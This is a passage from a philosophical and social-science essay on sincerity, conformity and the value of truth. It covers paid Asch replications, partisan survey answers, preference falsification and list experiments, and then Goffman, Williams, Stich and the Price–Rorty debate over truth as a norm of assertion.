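Asch's subjects lost nothing by giving a wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with a reward for correct answers. Each participant sat with five accomplices, who gave wrong answers on six of ten trials. All participants received 20 Swiss francs for attending, and about half received another franc for each correct answer.

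Participants were wrong on 33 per cent of the critical trials without the extra payment of a franc, close to Asch's figure, and on 25 per cent with it. The payment therefore removed about a quarter of the errors, presumably in part because some participants had known the right answer but been unwilling to say it.

The errors that remained are harder to interpret. Some participants in Bern may have believed the group, while others may have known it was wrong and preferred losing a franc to disagreeing. Payment gives people a reason to say what they believe, but those who think the group is right will follow it more readily when correct answers earn money. This may explain why earlier studies of payment had mixed results. In one that Franzen and Mader describe, Robert Baron and colleagues asked people to identify suspects in the presence of two accomplices who gave wrong answers. Payment halved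 conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was difficult.

The same participants then answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. Franzen and Mader varied at random whether the accomplices all said yes or all said no. Of the participants, 72 per cent favoured giving trade unions more power when the accomplices did, compared with 29 per cent when the accomplices opposed it. Across the five questions, the group's answer changed the share of participants who said yes by an average of 38 percentage points.

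Groups seem to influence people's political opinions at least as easily as their judgments of line lengths. But participants may have had no settled view on subjects such as the employers' association, and someone without a view can follow the group without hiding anything. Franzen and Mader recorded only what participants said in front of the others. To find out whether participants had changed their minds, researchers would have to ask them again in private.

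### Party loyalty in surveys

In surveys, Democrats and Republicans in the United States often disagree about plain facts, such as whether unemployment has risen under a particular president. They may believe different things, but because a survey answer has few consequences, they might also be answering to support their party. Political scientists call this partisan cheerleading or expressive responding. Other party members aren't there to approve of the answers, so respondents who do this may only be trying to feel like loyal members.

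In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested whether Democrats and Republicans disagree less about political facts when they are rewarded for correct answers. In the first experiment, a chance to win a prize for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by about 55 per cent. In the second, small payments for correct answers reduced it by about 60 per cent, or by about 80 per cent when the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know". They concluded that the apparent gulf between the parties may be "more illusory than real".

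Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna reported two surveys about economic conditions in which some respondents could earn money for correct answers and others only saw a message asking them to be accurate. Both treatments significantly reduced the differences between the parties' supporters, with payment removing roughly half. The message had this effect even though it gave respondents no financial reason to change their answers. Prior and his colleagues suggest that many people treat such questions as requests for an opinion unless something prompts them to do otherwise.

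Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed survey respondents two unlabelled photographs and asked which showed more people, a question that required no knowledge. One photograph was of the crowd at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and the other was of the visibly larger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. They ran the survey just after Trump's inauguration, when his press secretary was making false claims about the size of the crowd. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters chose the smaller crowd, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters and 3 per cent of people who had not voted.

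It's hard to believe that many of the 15 per cent misjudged the photographs. They probably recognised them and gave the answer that supported Trump. Some may have been careless or suspected a trick, but that should be true of the other groups too. The result shows that some people will say obviously false things out of loyalty, though most Trump voters did not.

### What payment brings out

Payment can shrink the gap even if people weren't hiding what they believed, and it can leave insincere answers unchanged.

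Take a respondent who thinks it 70 per cent likely that unemployment fell and 30 per cent likely that it rose, and whose party would like it to have risen. If a correct answer pays 10 cents, she can expect to earn 7 cents by saying "fell" and 3 cents by saying "rose". Supporting her party costs her

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents

and she will still do so if it is worth more than 4 cents to her. If she were only 52 per cent confident that unemployment fell, loyalty would cost her less than half a cent. Small payments therefore have little effect on people who are unsure, and the gap that remains may still contain some cheerleading.

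Paying respondents for "don't know" as well as for correct answers discourages guessing. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and pays 10 cents for the correct one and 3 cents for "don't know". A respondent with no idea has a 25 per cent chance of guessing correctly, which is worth 2.5 cents, so she does better to admit her ignorance. Without this payment, she might have guessed whatever flattered her party. Such a guess wouldn't be a lie, because she had no contrary belief to hide, but it wouldn't express a firm belief either. Bullock and colleagues found that adding this payment reduced the partisan gap further, which suggests that guesses made up a good part of it. This fits their finding that Americans know little about politics but often realise how little they know.

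Respondents may also give the answer they expect the researcher to count as correct. Someone who thinks the government falsifies its unemployment figures may know the official rate is 5 per cent but believe the true rate is 15. He says 15 when he isn't paid for correct answers, but 5 when he is, because he assumes the researcher will check his answer against the official figure. Payment shrinks the gap between the parties but makes his answer less sincere.

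Later studies have found less insincerity than the payment experiments suggested. In 2018 Adam Berinsky published several experiments designed to discourage expressive answers about two rumours, that Obama is a Muslim and that people in the federal government knew in advance about the attacks of 11 September 2001. None of the experiments greatly changed how many people endorsed the rumours. Matthew Graham and Omer Yair likewise found little sign that Trump voters were insincere when they said that fraud had decided the 2020 election. *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020) describes a study that reached a similar conclusion about political facts more generally.

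These findings conflict less than they seem to. Few people have firm beliefs about economic statistics, so many of their answers are guesses, which a few cents can change. People may have heard a rumour about a politician often and thought about it, however. Bullock and colleagues' conclusion seems too strong if it means that partisans secretly agree. Their evidence better supports the view that many partisans have no definite belief about the facts they seem to disagree on.

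### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran was interested in societies where people risk a great deal by being honest, unlike most survey respondents in a democracy. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used "preference falsification" to mean misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. Havel's greengrocer is a standard example. Kuran also wrote about knowledge falsification, or misrepresenting what one believes, which is closer to insincere assertion. Each kind tends to lead to the other, since someone who pretends to support a policy usually has to pretend to believe the arguments for it.

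Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part. In a simplified example, he imagines a society of ten people, each of whom will oppose the government openly once a certain percentage of the population already does so. Their thresholds are

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person protests whatever the others do, which brings open opposition to 10 per cent. Nobody else has a threshold that low, so opposition stays there. Suppose the second person then has an unpleasant experience with an official, and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. She joins the first, and opposition reaches 20 per cent. That is enough for the third person to join, which brings it to 30 per cent and prompts the fourth, and so on until 90 per cent are protesting. Seven of these people changed what they said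 in public although their thresholds stayed the same.

The example shows how a society can look loyal shortly before it revolts, but it does not show that any particular society was like this. Nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand. Asking people afterwards is unreliable, as Kuran recognised, because once a government has fallen they have reason to exaggerate how much they had disliked it.

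### List experiments

A list experiment tries to measure falsification while people still have a reason to hide their views. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of, say, three politicians and says how many of them it supports, without saying which. The other group sees the same list with a fourth name, the one that people may be afraid to answer honestly about. Since the groups are otherwise alike on average, any difference between their average answers should come from the fourth name. If the averages are 1.1 and 1.9, then

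1.9 − 1.1 = 0.8

so about 80 per cent of people support the fourth politician. A respondent who answers "two" has not told anyone whether that politician is one of the two.

Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015, when polls gave Vladimir Putin very high approval ratings. They estimated his support at about 80 per cent, within 10 percentage points of the figure from direct questions, and concluded that his popularity was largely real. Even the small difference may not have been due to fear, because when they tried the method with names nobody had reason to fear, they found signs that people undercount when a list is longer.

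The method doesn't fully protect respondents, because someone who supports none of the four politicians can answer honestly only by saying "none", which reveals that he does not support Putin. If such people say "one" to be safe, the estimate is too high. The method is also imprecise. With 500 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about 0.9 around the average, the margin of error is roughly 11 percentage points, compared with 2 or 3 for asking all 1,000 directly. A list experiment of that size could detect pretending by half the population but could easily miss it if only a twentieth were pretending.

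Like anonymous buttons, a list can only remove a reason for hiding an answer from other people, so it can't reveal a view that respondents hide from themselves. The few of Asch's subjects who thought they had always chosen the line that looked right would have given the same answers on an anonymous form.

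## What separates valuing truth from cynicism about it?

Asch saw a kind of cynicism in the student who went along with answers he suspected were a farce. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word more generally in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), which analysed ordinary behaviour as though it were theatre. He called performers sincere if they believe in the impression they create, and cynical if they don't believe in it and care what the audience thinks only as a means to something else.

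A cynical performer needn't be selfish. Goffman mentions doctors who give placebos, and shoe clerks who sell a customer a shoe that fits but tell her it is the size she wants to hear. He also thought people move between sincerity and cynicism. A recruit may at first follow army etiquette to avoid punishment and later follow it so as not to shame his unit. Medical students often set their ideals aside while they learn to pass exams, and take them up again after they qualify. Some people are in between, such as shamans who know they use sleight of hand but still consult other shamans when their own children are ill.

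Goffman distinguishes performers by whether they believe in their own act, but we can't infer from this whether they value truth. The receptionist who repeats that the bridge is safe is sincere in his sense, although she has never tried to find out. The doctor who gives the placebo counts as cynical, but she may take great care over her diagnoses. A cynic about truth is truthful only as a means to approval or advantage, so she may say what she believes all her life if doing so always benefits her.

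### Sham and fake inquiry

The difference also shows in how people form opinions. The philosopher Susan Haack (1995) takes the term "sham reasoning" from Peirce, who used it for what looks like inquiry but is meant to make a case for a conclusion fixed in advance. Butterflies and Wheels' *Sham Inquiry* quotes her as saying that the sham reasoner's commitment to his conclusion is already "evidence- and argument-proof". She contrasts him with the fake reasoner, who doesn't care whether his conclusion is true but thinks he will benefit from arguing for it.

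Suppose the man who designed a bridge reviews its inspection reports. He is certain that the bridge is safe, so he copies out the good results and blames the instruments for the bad ones. He is a sham reasoner. A consultant who would write a report for either side, depending on who hires her, is a fake reasoner. She would change her conclusion if her client wanted a different one, but the designer would keep his regardless of what a client wanted or what the evidence showed.

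Only the consultant is a cynic. The designer believes what he says and may have staked his career on it, so he passes most tests of sincerity. But he doesn't value truth the way an inquirer does, because he has stopped letting the facts affect his opinion.

Haack thinks that pressure on academics to publish encourages both kinds of pretence. Peirce feared that if sham reasoning became common, people would come "to look on reasoning as mainly decorative" and would lose their conception of truth. He thought the difference lay in motive, and Haack's *Serious Philosophy* opens with Peirce's remark that the motive is the most essential thing. People's motives can change, as those of Goffman's recruit do. Haack admires Samuel Butler's novel *The Way of All Flesh* for following its hero, Ernest Pontifex, as he slowly grows out of beliefs he only thinks he holds and inquiries that are only for show.

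### Williams's genealogy

Peirce's fear raises the question of what people would lose if they stopped caring about truth. Bernard Williams answered it in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) with a genealogy, a story about how something arose or might have arisen. He adapted the method from Edward Craig, who had explained the concept of knowledge by people's need to identify good informants. *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality* (Queloz 2018) reconstructs the argument.

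Williams begins his story with a small society whose members share a language but have no writing and little technology. He calls this the State of Nature and intends it as a simplified model, not a guess about prehistory. The members need to know about food and danger, but each can be in only one place at a time. A woman on the hill can see a bear that a man by the river can't, so they all do better if they pool their information.

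The pool is useful only if what people put into it is mostly true. This requires two dispositions, which Williams calls Accuracy and Sincerity. Accuracy means taking trouble to get one's beliefs right, and Sincerity means telling others what one actually believes. The woman on the hill needs both, since her honest report of a bear would not help the man if she had mistaken a bush for one.

The difficulty is that one person's Accuracy and Sincerity mostly benefit other people. To use invented numbers, suppose there are ten villagers, and that making a careful, honest report costs a villager 2 units of effort but is worth 1 unit to each of the other nine. If everyone contributes, each villager gains

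9 − 2 = 7

A villager who listens to the others but doesn't contribute gains 9. Whatever the others do, she is 2 units better off saving herself the effort. But if all ten reason this way, nobody reports anything and everyone gets 0.

A bad reputation would deter some free riders. But a villager who cares only about her reputation has reason to be careful and honest only where others can check what she says, and people depend on informants most for things they can't check, such as what is on the far side of the hill. Williams concludes that the practice can resist free riders only if people are "bloody-minded rather than benefit-minded" and treat Accuracy and Sincerity as worth having for their own sake.

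Seeing that valuing truthfulness would be useful doesn't make anyone value it. Williams adds that people must be able to make sense of the value "from the inside", by connecting it to other things they care about. The ancient Greeks understood truthfulness in terms of honour and shame, while others have connected it with freedom from manipulation and with self-respect. Nobody can predict these connections from the State of Nature, so Williams turns to real history in the second half of his book.

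Queloz qualifies Williams's conclusion. He notes that a society that systematically rewarded truthfulness could in principle make it unnecessary for people to value truthfulness for itself. He also mentions recent work on whether individual inquirers need to value truth for a community to find it. But a society can reward true reports only if someone can tell which ones are true, so the villagers' problem returns wherever nobody can.

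### Why a useful origin need not debunk the value

Learning where a value came from can make it hard to keep. Nietzsche traced Christian morality to powerless people's resentment of their superiors, and a Christian who accepted this account could hardly keep seeing her morality as an expression of love. Williams traces truthfulness to people's need for reliable information, but a truthful person can accept his account and still care about telling the truth.

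Colin McGinn objected in The New York Review of Books that showing a virtue has a function proves only that it is valuable as a means. Williams wanted to show that truthfulness is valuable in itself, and McGinn thought Williams's story did nothing to support this. If the story shows only that truthfulness makes people better off, it also seems to be a roundabout version of utilitarianism, which Williams spent much of his career attacking.

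Williams's answer depends on his account of intrinsic value. He thinks that something is intrinsically good if human beings need, or nearly need, to treat it as an intrinsic good and can coherently do so. In that case, he denies that people are only pretending that it is good in itself, because there is nothing more to its being good in itself than this.

Queloz separates two claims that McGinn's objection runs together. Truthfulness is valuable in itself, and people's *valuing it in itself* is useful. The claims are about different things, so they can both be true. He calls this pattern self-effacing functionality. Applied to truthfulness, it has four parts:

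- Functionality: being truthful makes a useful difference to the lives of people who practise it.
- Autonomy: their motives for being truthful don't depend on its being useful in the particular case.
- Dependence: the practice would be unstable or ineffective if their motives did depend on this.
- Explanatory connection: people have the independent motives because the practice depends on them.

Valuing truthfulness differs from liking sweet fruit. People eat sweet fruit because they like it, and perhaps they like it because fruit is good for them. But if they stopped liking it, they could still eat it for their health. Truthfulness would suffer much more if people practised it only for its benefits.

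The fourth condition is the hardest to establish, because a practice's need for a motive doesn't produce the motive. Something else has to, such as parents teaching their children to be ashamed of lying. Still, Queloz's distinction answers the objection that the genealogy contradicts itself. A parent can know that families do better when parents love their children for their own sake, and knowing this needn't make her love conditional on the benefits.

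A review of Williams's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the further worry that deception can be useful too. A doctor may comfort a dying child with a lie, and Plato thought a city could benefit from a noble one. If usefulness vindicates truthfulness, it might seem to vindicate deception as well. But deception doesn't need to be valued for itself, as Williams thinks truthfulness does. The doctor can lie out of kindness, and her lie comforts the child only because he generally trusts what she tells him.

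A cynic could accept all this and be glad that other people value truth, because that makes deceiving them worthwhile. Queloz concedes that the genealogy gives a determined deceiver no reason to stop. It supports people who already care about truth by showing that they aren't victims of an illusion, but it can't persuade anyone else to care.

### Rorty's demand for a test

Richard Rorty, whose own view of truth was among the book's targets, reviewed it in the London Review of Books. He asked how anyone could tell whether people treat something as an intrinsic good. When asked why trustworthiness is good, people say that society would break down if everybody lied, which sounds like a remark about consequences rather than a claim that trustworthiness is good in itself. Williams might reply that this isn't their real reason, but Rorty would then ask what behaviour would reveal the real one.

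The cynic is right that people's explanations of why they are honest don't settle whether they value truth. But the usual explanation, that society would break down if everybody lied, is a strange one for a cynic to act on. One engineer's lie about one bridge won't cause that breakdown, so the thought of it gives her no self-interested reason to be honest today. Queloz, following Williams, points out that this thought moves only people who already share in ethical life to some extent. Someone who refrains from a safe and profitable lie because of it is not calculating her own benefit.

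This also suggests the kind of test Rorty asks for, which is to see what people do when being truthful no longer benefits them. Rorty might reply that a person who tells the truth to her own disadvantage could have some other purpose, such as a clear conscience. But if her conscience would trouble her only because she had misled someone, she already cares about more than the benefits of being truthful.

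### Useful falsehoods

Both Williams and his reviewers assume that people want true beliefs. Stephen Stich questioned this in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), asking why anyone should prefer true beliefs to useful ones. In his example, Harry correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7.45. He catches it and dies when it crashes. If he had falsely believed that it left an hour later, he would have missed it and lived.

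Harry's case shows that a particular false belief can be more useful than the true one, but it doesn't give him a policy he could have followed. To choose his beliefs for their usefulness, he would have had to know which ones would be useful, and for that he needed a true belief about the crash. With that belief, he could have stayed at home without deceiving himself about the timetable.

The State of Nature supports the same reply. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines that whenever a villager shouts that a bear is coming, it is really an enemy in a bear suit. The false warning works because everyone runs away, but a villager who lay still, hoping the bear would lose interest, would be making a fatal mistake. Speakers rarely know what all their hearers will do with a piece of information. A speaker who shares only what is useful has to decide for the hearers what their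 ends are, whereas each hearer can use the truth for her own ends.

Stich's deeper argument starts from the premise that a belief is true or false only if something determines which state of the world it represents. He argues that the ordinary way of matching beliefs with states of the world is one of many possible, and that people have it because of their particular history. Other ways would yield rival properties, which he calls TRUTH\* and so on. He sees no good reason to care more about having true beliefs than TRUE\* ones.

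This challenge is hard for a solitary thinker to answer, but it has less force for speakers, who need to match words with the world in the same way as their hearers. A villager who shouted "bear" when the sentence was TRUE\* but false would send people running for no reason. If the whole village adopted her scheme, that scheme would be what "true" meant for their sentences. This reply explains why speakers should keep to a shared scheme, but it doesn't show that their scheme is better than every alternative.

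Shamik Dasgupta, in *Undoing the Truth Fetish*, attacks the idea that truth has authority over what people believe regardless of their purposes. The word "fetish" suggests people who revere something after forgetting why it mattered. Devotion to truth is easy to portray this way. For example, the question of how many grains of sand were on a particular beach last Tuesday has a true answer, but nobody is worse off for not knowing it.

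The criticism applies to philosophers who think we would have to believe the truth even if it had no connection to anything in human life, but not to Williams. He said that, strictly speaking, truth isn't the sort of thing that can have a value, and that "the value of truth" is shorthand for the value of being truthful. He also refused to explain this value by anything above or independent of human beings. Valuing truth for itself doesn't require collecting as many truths as possible. An engineer who doesn't care how many grains of sand there are can still refuse to make up a number when a child asks her.

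### Signs that a speaker values truth

If valuing truth differs from cynicism in what a person would do once truthfulness no longer benefited them, outsiders have to infer the difference. Goffman's example of such an inference is a crofter's wife in Shetland who would serve a visitor local dishes and listen politely to his compliments while watching how quickly he lifted his fork. She trusted his eating more than his compliments because it was harder for him to control. But a visitor who realises she is watching can eat faster. Goffman calls this an information game, in which each side can always add another round. Four likely signs of valuing truth can all be faked in the same way.

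**Effort spent on finding out.** Someone who wants to know whether the bridge is safe will check things nobody asked her to check, while someone who only wants to seem knowledgeable has little reason to, and checking may even spoil the effect. Goffman's example is a baseball umpire who has to announce his decision instantly to look certain, and so gives up the moment's thought that might have made him certain. But a clever cynic will work hard where people can see her, or leave her notes where they will find them. Sham reasoning can take effort too, as when the designer spends weeks on his inspection reports. The engineer's effort is more revealing if she seeks out the test most likely to prove her wrong, and does so without telling anyone.

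**Unprompted retraction.** An engineer notices a mistake in a report that she has already delivered. Suppose that admitting it would cost her 6 units in embarrassment but gain her 2 for candour, a net cost of 4. If she keeps quiet and someone else finds the mistake, she will lose 20. With a probability *p* that someone will find it, a cynic will own up when

20*p* > 4

or when the chance of discovery is more than 20 per cent. If half the office was about to read the report, her retraction reveals little about her. If she alone could have spotted the error, it reveals more. A cynic can exploit this too, by owning up to trivial mistakes, or even planting a few, so that people trust her silence about serious ones.

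Unwelcome verdicts are good evidence of what the engineer believes only if she has nothing to gain by displeasing the chair. A cynic might fail several unimportant footbridges this year to gain a reputation for independence, so that the board will believe her when she passes a dangerous bridge next year. She might also be trying to please someone else, such as a newspaper that enjoys criticising the chair. Bad news is harder to explain as a performance when it is unwelcome to the speaker herself, such as a finding that the method she is famous for doesn't work, though some people have become more famous by reporting such findings.

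How people act when a lie is unlikely to be detected most directly distinguishes those who value truth from those who are cynical about it, because approval and punishment no longer influence the choice. McGinn imagines an acquaintance who asks whether you have seen a $100 bill he left lying about. You spot it under a plate, and a lie would make you $100 richer, but you blurt out that it is right there. For McGinn, what matters about sincerity is that it is "not calculated to benefit the speaker".

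An observer can learn how someone behaves in private only by watching secretly. Shetland islanders enjoyed watching from their dark cottages as a neighbour put on a sociable smile just before he reached the door. Some visitors guessed they were being watched and began smiling a long way off. A cautious cynic can likewise behave well whenever she isn't sure she is alone.

Even if she can't recognise the secret checks, a few of them won't reveal much. Suppose a cynic lies on 5 per cent of the occasions when she thinks that nobody will find out, and that checks fall on such occasions at random. The probability that she passes ten checks is

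0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

It would take 59 checks to bring this below 5 per cent. If she lies only in the rare cases where much is at stake, an observer who checks everyday cases may never catch her.

The four signs are more informative together, since a cynic has to keep up all of them at once, for years and in front of different audiences. Goffman thought that people are better at seeing through performances than at giving them, so the observer usually has the advantage. But his own examples suggest that the cynic may also change. If she checks her work in private, corrects errors that nobody would find and reports bad news even when it harms her, she may end up like the recruit, who came to care about what he had at first only imitated. If she hasn't changed, Queloz's second condition still separates her from someone who values truth, because her motive depends on the benefits and she would stop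 if she became certain that they had ended.

Someone who values truth can also look cynical. An engineer may keep quiet about a bad result because she has children to feed and has seen what happened to the last person who spoke up. People who value truth may also lie for good reasons. Williams thought that some questioners, such as a murderer looking for his victim, forfeit their right to the truth. Lying to such a questioner isn't evidence of cynicism, especially if it puts the speaker at risk.

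### Doubting other people's motives

People who look for such signs may seem cynical themselves, but in a different sense of the word. According to Ian James Kidd in Cardiff University's *The ambivalence of cynicism* (2022), this second kind of cynic thinks people's real motives are likely to differ from the ones they profess and to be morally worse. When a hotel asks guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, such a cynic suspects that it wants to save money on laundry.

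This cynic may care a great deal about truth. Kidd mentions Diogenes, the ancient Greek Cynic, and Michel Foucault's lectures on the courage to tell people unwelcome truths. Goffman had a reputation as a cynic of this sort. *Goffman's revisions* (1989) attributes it to his portrayal of the self as a manipulative confidence trickster, but adds that he quietly challenged that portrayal when he revised his 1956 text for the 1959 edition. He could suspect everyone of performing and still take great care to describe the performances correctly.

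The two kinds of cynicism can occur together, since someone who thinks nobody else cares about truth may see little point in caring about it herself. But Kidd insists that a good cynic only makes sure people consider the unflattering explanation, and doesn't demand that it be correct. If the engineer reports a fault in her own bridge, the cynic may reasonably wonder whether she wants to look honest. If he would dismiss anything else she did in the same way, then evidence can't change his low opinion of her, just as it couldn't change the designer's confidence in his bridge.

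## Does pragmatism reduce truth to social acceptance?

A person can be cynical about truth only if she sees a difference between getting things right and getting others to accept what she says. Some pragmatists doubt that this difference matters in practice. Pragmatism, a tradition begun by C. S. Peirce and William James in nineteenth-century America, explains ideas by what they contribute to practice. Richard Rorty, a recent pragmatist, argued that people can't pursue truth as a goal separate from justifying their beliefs.

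Critics often read Rorty as defining truth as acceptance, and in 1979 he did describe it as "what our peers will, ceteris paribus, let us get away with saying". But in *Consequences of Pragmatism*, Rorty (1982) instead held that philosophers shouldn't expect to have an interesting theory of truth. According to Knowles (2026), in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism*, Rorty also thought it pointless to call a statement true for one person and false for another. He recognised several uses of the word "true", including to endorse what someone has said and to express caution, as when people say that a belief is justified but perhaps not true. The caution is a reminder that a future audience may raise objections nobody has thought of yet.

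In a 1995 paper on whether truth is a goal of inquiry, Rorty argued from the pragmatist maxim that what makes no difference to practice should make no difference to philosophy. Suppose one engineer wants her verdict on a bridge to be true, while a colleague wants only to be justified in giving his. Both have to inspect the cables, check the calculations and answer objections. Neither can compare a verdict directly with the bridge, because an inspection only gives them further beliefs to reason from. Rorty took this point from Donald Davidson, who held that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. The state of the bridge can affect the engineers' verdicts only through the evidence that justifies them. The two engineers therefore do the same things, so by the maxim philosophers should stop treating truth as a goal beyond justification.

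Rorty accepts that a justified belief can be false. He denies only that anyone can use this fact when deciding what to believe.

### The honest speaker and the successful conformist

The argument works well if being justified means having the best evidence one can get, but less well if it means satisfying an audience. Rorty often wrote as though justification always required an audience.

Suppose that one in ten bridges of a certain type has corroded cables. Photographs reveal the corrosion in 20 per cent of the bad cases and an ultrasonic test reveals it in 90 per cent, and neither test ever gives a false alarm. If the photographs look clean, the probability of corrosion is still

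(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.98

or about 8 per cent. After a clean ultrasonic test it is 0.01/0.91, or about 1 per cent. The chair of the meeting will accept either test. An engineer who wants only to satisfy the chair will stop at the photographs, whereas one who wants to be right has a reason to go on.

Rorty could answer that the chair isn't the only possible audience. A panel of metallurgists would ask for the ultrasonic test, so the more careful engineer is trying to justify her verdict to better judges. But if they are better judges because they are more often right about bridges, this answer still relies on the notion of truth. Rorty would say instead that people can rank audiences only by the standards they already have. Voparil (2026) reads him in a similar way, as still endorsing reasoned judgements of better and worse, based on "practice-intrinsic standards of correctness".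 On this reading, the engineer who stops at the photographs fails by the standards of engineering, even if the chair is satisfied.

This distinguishes an honest speaker from someone who conforms to one badly informed listener, but not from someone who conforms to the whole profession. If every engineer accepts photographs, an engineer who says whatever the profession accepts meets every existing standard, and Rorty has no obvious way to say what she lacks.

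### Three norms

Huw Price replied to Rorty by accepting the pragmatist maxim and arguing that a norm of truth makes a very large difference to practice. Price (2026), in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*, recalls that he presented the reply at a workshop in 1999 with Rorty in the room. He published it in 2003 as "Truth as Convenient Friction". It distinguishes three norms of assertion, each of which states when other people have grounds for censuring a speaker:

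- Sincerity: A speaker is open to censure if she asserts that p without believing that p.
- Personal warranted assertibility: She is open to censure if she asserts that p without adequate grounds, by her own lights, for believing that p.
- Truth: She is open to censure if she asserts that p and it is not the case that p.

An engineer who lies about the bridge breaks the sincerity norm, and one who bluffs without checking it breaks the norm of warrant. A careful engineer who checks the bridge and sincerely calls it safe, but is wrong because of hidden corrosion, breaks only the truth norm. The grounds for censure are only provisional, so her colleagues may decide on reflection not to blame her.

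Price's truth norm closely resembles the truth rule in the debate about norms of assertion, but he asks what people would lose if they stopped holding one another to it.

### The Mo'ans

To find out, he imagines a community that requires only sincerity and personal warrant of its speakers. Its members, whom he calls the Mo'ans, make "merely opinionated assertions". If a Mo'an says something she doesn't believe or has no grounds for, the others criticise her. If she meets both requirements, they don't object, even when they believe the opposite.

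Suppose one Mo'an says that the river is shallow enough to cross and another says that it isn't. Each establishes that the other is sincere and has reasons. They then leave the matter there, as two diners might after ordering different dishes. Neither takes the disagreement as a sign that one of them is mistaken. Price describes their talk as a "chatter of disengaged monologues".

The Mo'ans could still have the word "true". A Mo'an might say "That's true" to show that she shares an opinion, just as a diner might say "Same for me". So using the word doesn't require following the truth norm, and somebody could follow the norm without having the word.

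Outside Moa, people come close to talking like this when they deliberately cancel the truth norm. One person can say "My own opinion is that p" and another can reply "Mine is that it's not" without either having to give way. Philosophers call such exchanges no-fault disagreements because nobody seems to be at fault, and the usual examples concern taste. People who think strawberry ice cream is best rarely accuse those who prefer chocolate of error, or the reverse. Knowles explains that Price regards such cases as exceptions which show that a truth norm usually applies.

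### Room for error and a push to argue

Price considers two accounts of what the truth norm contributes. On the passive account, it gives speakers the idea that they could be wrong even when they are sincere and have good grounds. Without this idea, a Mo'an who had done her best by her own standards would have no reason to look for better ones.

This can't be the whole explanation, because someone can understand that two people can't both be right and still not care which of them is. On the active account, which Price prefers, the norm also motivates people to try to resolve their disagreements. Each treats the other's disagreement as a fault, so both are uncomfortable until they resolve it, and whoever argues successfully wins the others' approval. Price quotes his earlier paper's description of truth as "the grit that makes our individual opinions engage with one another". If argument tends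 to improve people's opinions, a community with this habit will do better in the long run than the Mo'ans.

Speakers needn't have this benefit in mind, or any theory of what truth is. As a deflationist, Price thinks truth has no hidden nature, such as correspondence to the facts, for philosophers to discover. But he thinks other deflationists have overlooked how much people do with the notion.

### Rafters, chocolate and the wrong bus

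Rorty sent Price comments on the paper, and their exchange was published in 2010. His first objection was that people argue when they need to cooperate. Two people who both depend on the rafters have to settle a disagreement about them, but they can ignore a disagreement about chocolate unless the manufacturers decide to make only one flavour. If this explains when people look for agreement, we don't need a separate norm of truth.

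Price answered with the example of a stranger who names the wrong bus. Someone who overhears him will think he is mistaken, even if she isn't catching a bus and will never see him again. Knowles reports two further replies. The first is that philosophers argue at length about questions that affect no joint project. The second is that people can disagree about whether an opinion matters for cooperation, which Rorty's account seems unable to explain.

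Price and Rorty disagreed about when people treat a contrary opinion as mistaken. Price thought they do so by default, unless something suspends the norm, whereas Rorty thought they do so only when a practical need makes the norm apply. The way people talk favours Price here, because they add "in my opinion" or "for me" to avoid a challenge but can be challenged without adding anything.

Rorty could accept this and still defend much of his view. Since people never know who will need which piece of information, a habit of correcting mistakes would serve cooperation better than deciding each time whether to correct one. The bystander would then notice the stranger's mistake because buses usually matter to someone. People would have the norm because it helps them cooperate, but Price would still be right that they have it and that it applies by default.

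Knowles is more sympathetic to Rorty's original reply. People do let many disagreements drop, often with a dismissive "Whatever". A pragmatist who wants to reform intellectual life might also say philosophers should drop more of theirs. Knowles still thinks Price describes people's actual practice better.

### Could there be any Mo'ans?

Rorty also objected that the Mo'ans are impossible. If creatures never tried to correct one another, an interpreter would have no reason to think their noises were assertions. He added that people can't justify a belief by their own standards unless they already know what it is to justify one to others.

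Price thinks this objection helps his case, because if removing the truth norm would also remove assertion, the norm must make a difference to practice. In 2026 he adds that he could have called the story of the Mo'ans an "imaginary genealogy", Bernard Williams's term for stories such as Williams's own State of Nature.

This seems right, but the impossibility of the Mo'ans doesn't show which missing norm makes them impossible. They lack both a truth norm and communal warrant, the practice of holding speakers to shared standards of justification. Rorty can say that communal warrant is what they need to make assertions. A fairer comparison would be with a community that has sincerity, personal warrant and communal warrant but no further norm of truth.

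Suppose every engineer in such a community uses a manual that ignores metal fatigue. One engineer says a bridge is dangerous, although the manual classifies it as safe, and she can't yet give reasons her colleagues would accept. By communal standards, she is at fault, not her colleagues. Among people who have a truth norm, the bridge's safety remains an open question, and she can say that the whole profession is wrong. Price makes the general point that people can challenge their own community's standards and often have.

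Michael Bacon and David Macarthur have defended Rorty against this charge. According to Knowles, Macarthur says that Rorty's idea of justification is dynamic, because someone who meets her community's current standards is still under pressure to change her views when better information, arguments or methods appear. Bacon quotes Rorty's remark that many social movements and intellectual revolutions begin with unwarranted assertions. So Rorty can admire the engineer who rejects the manual. But if a claim can meet every standard anyone now has and still need correction, it is hard to see how the requirement to revise it differs from a truth norm except in name.

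### Rorty's concession

Rorty eventually conceded part of this. Bjørn Ramberg had argued from Davidson's work that people can't interpret one another at all without the idea of getting things right. In his 2000 reply, quoted in *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist* (Misak 2026), Rorty still rejected the definition of truth as accurate representation of the intrinsic nature of reality. But he said he had been mistaken to move from criticising that definition to denying that "true statements get things right", and he now agreed that people can get particular things, such as snow or a foreign policy, right or wrong.

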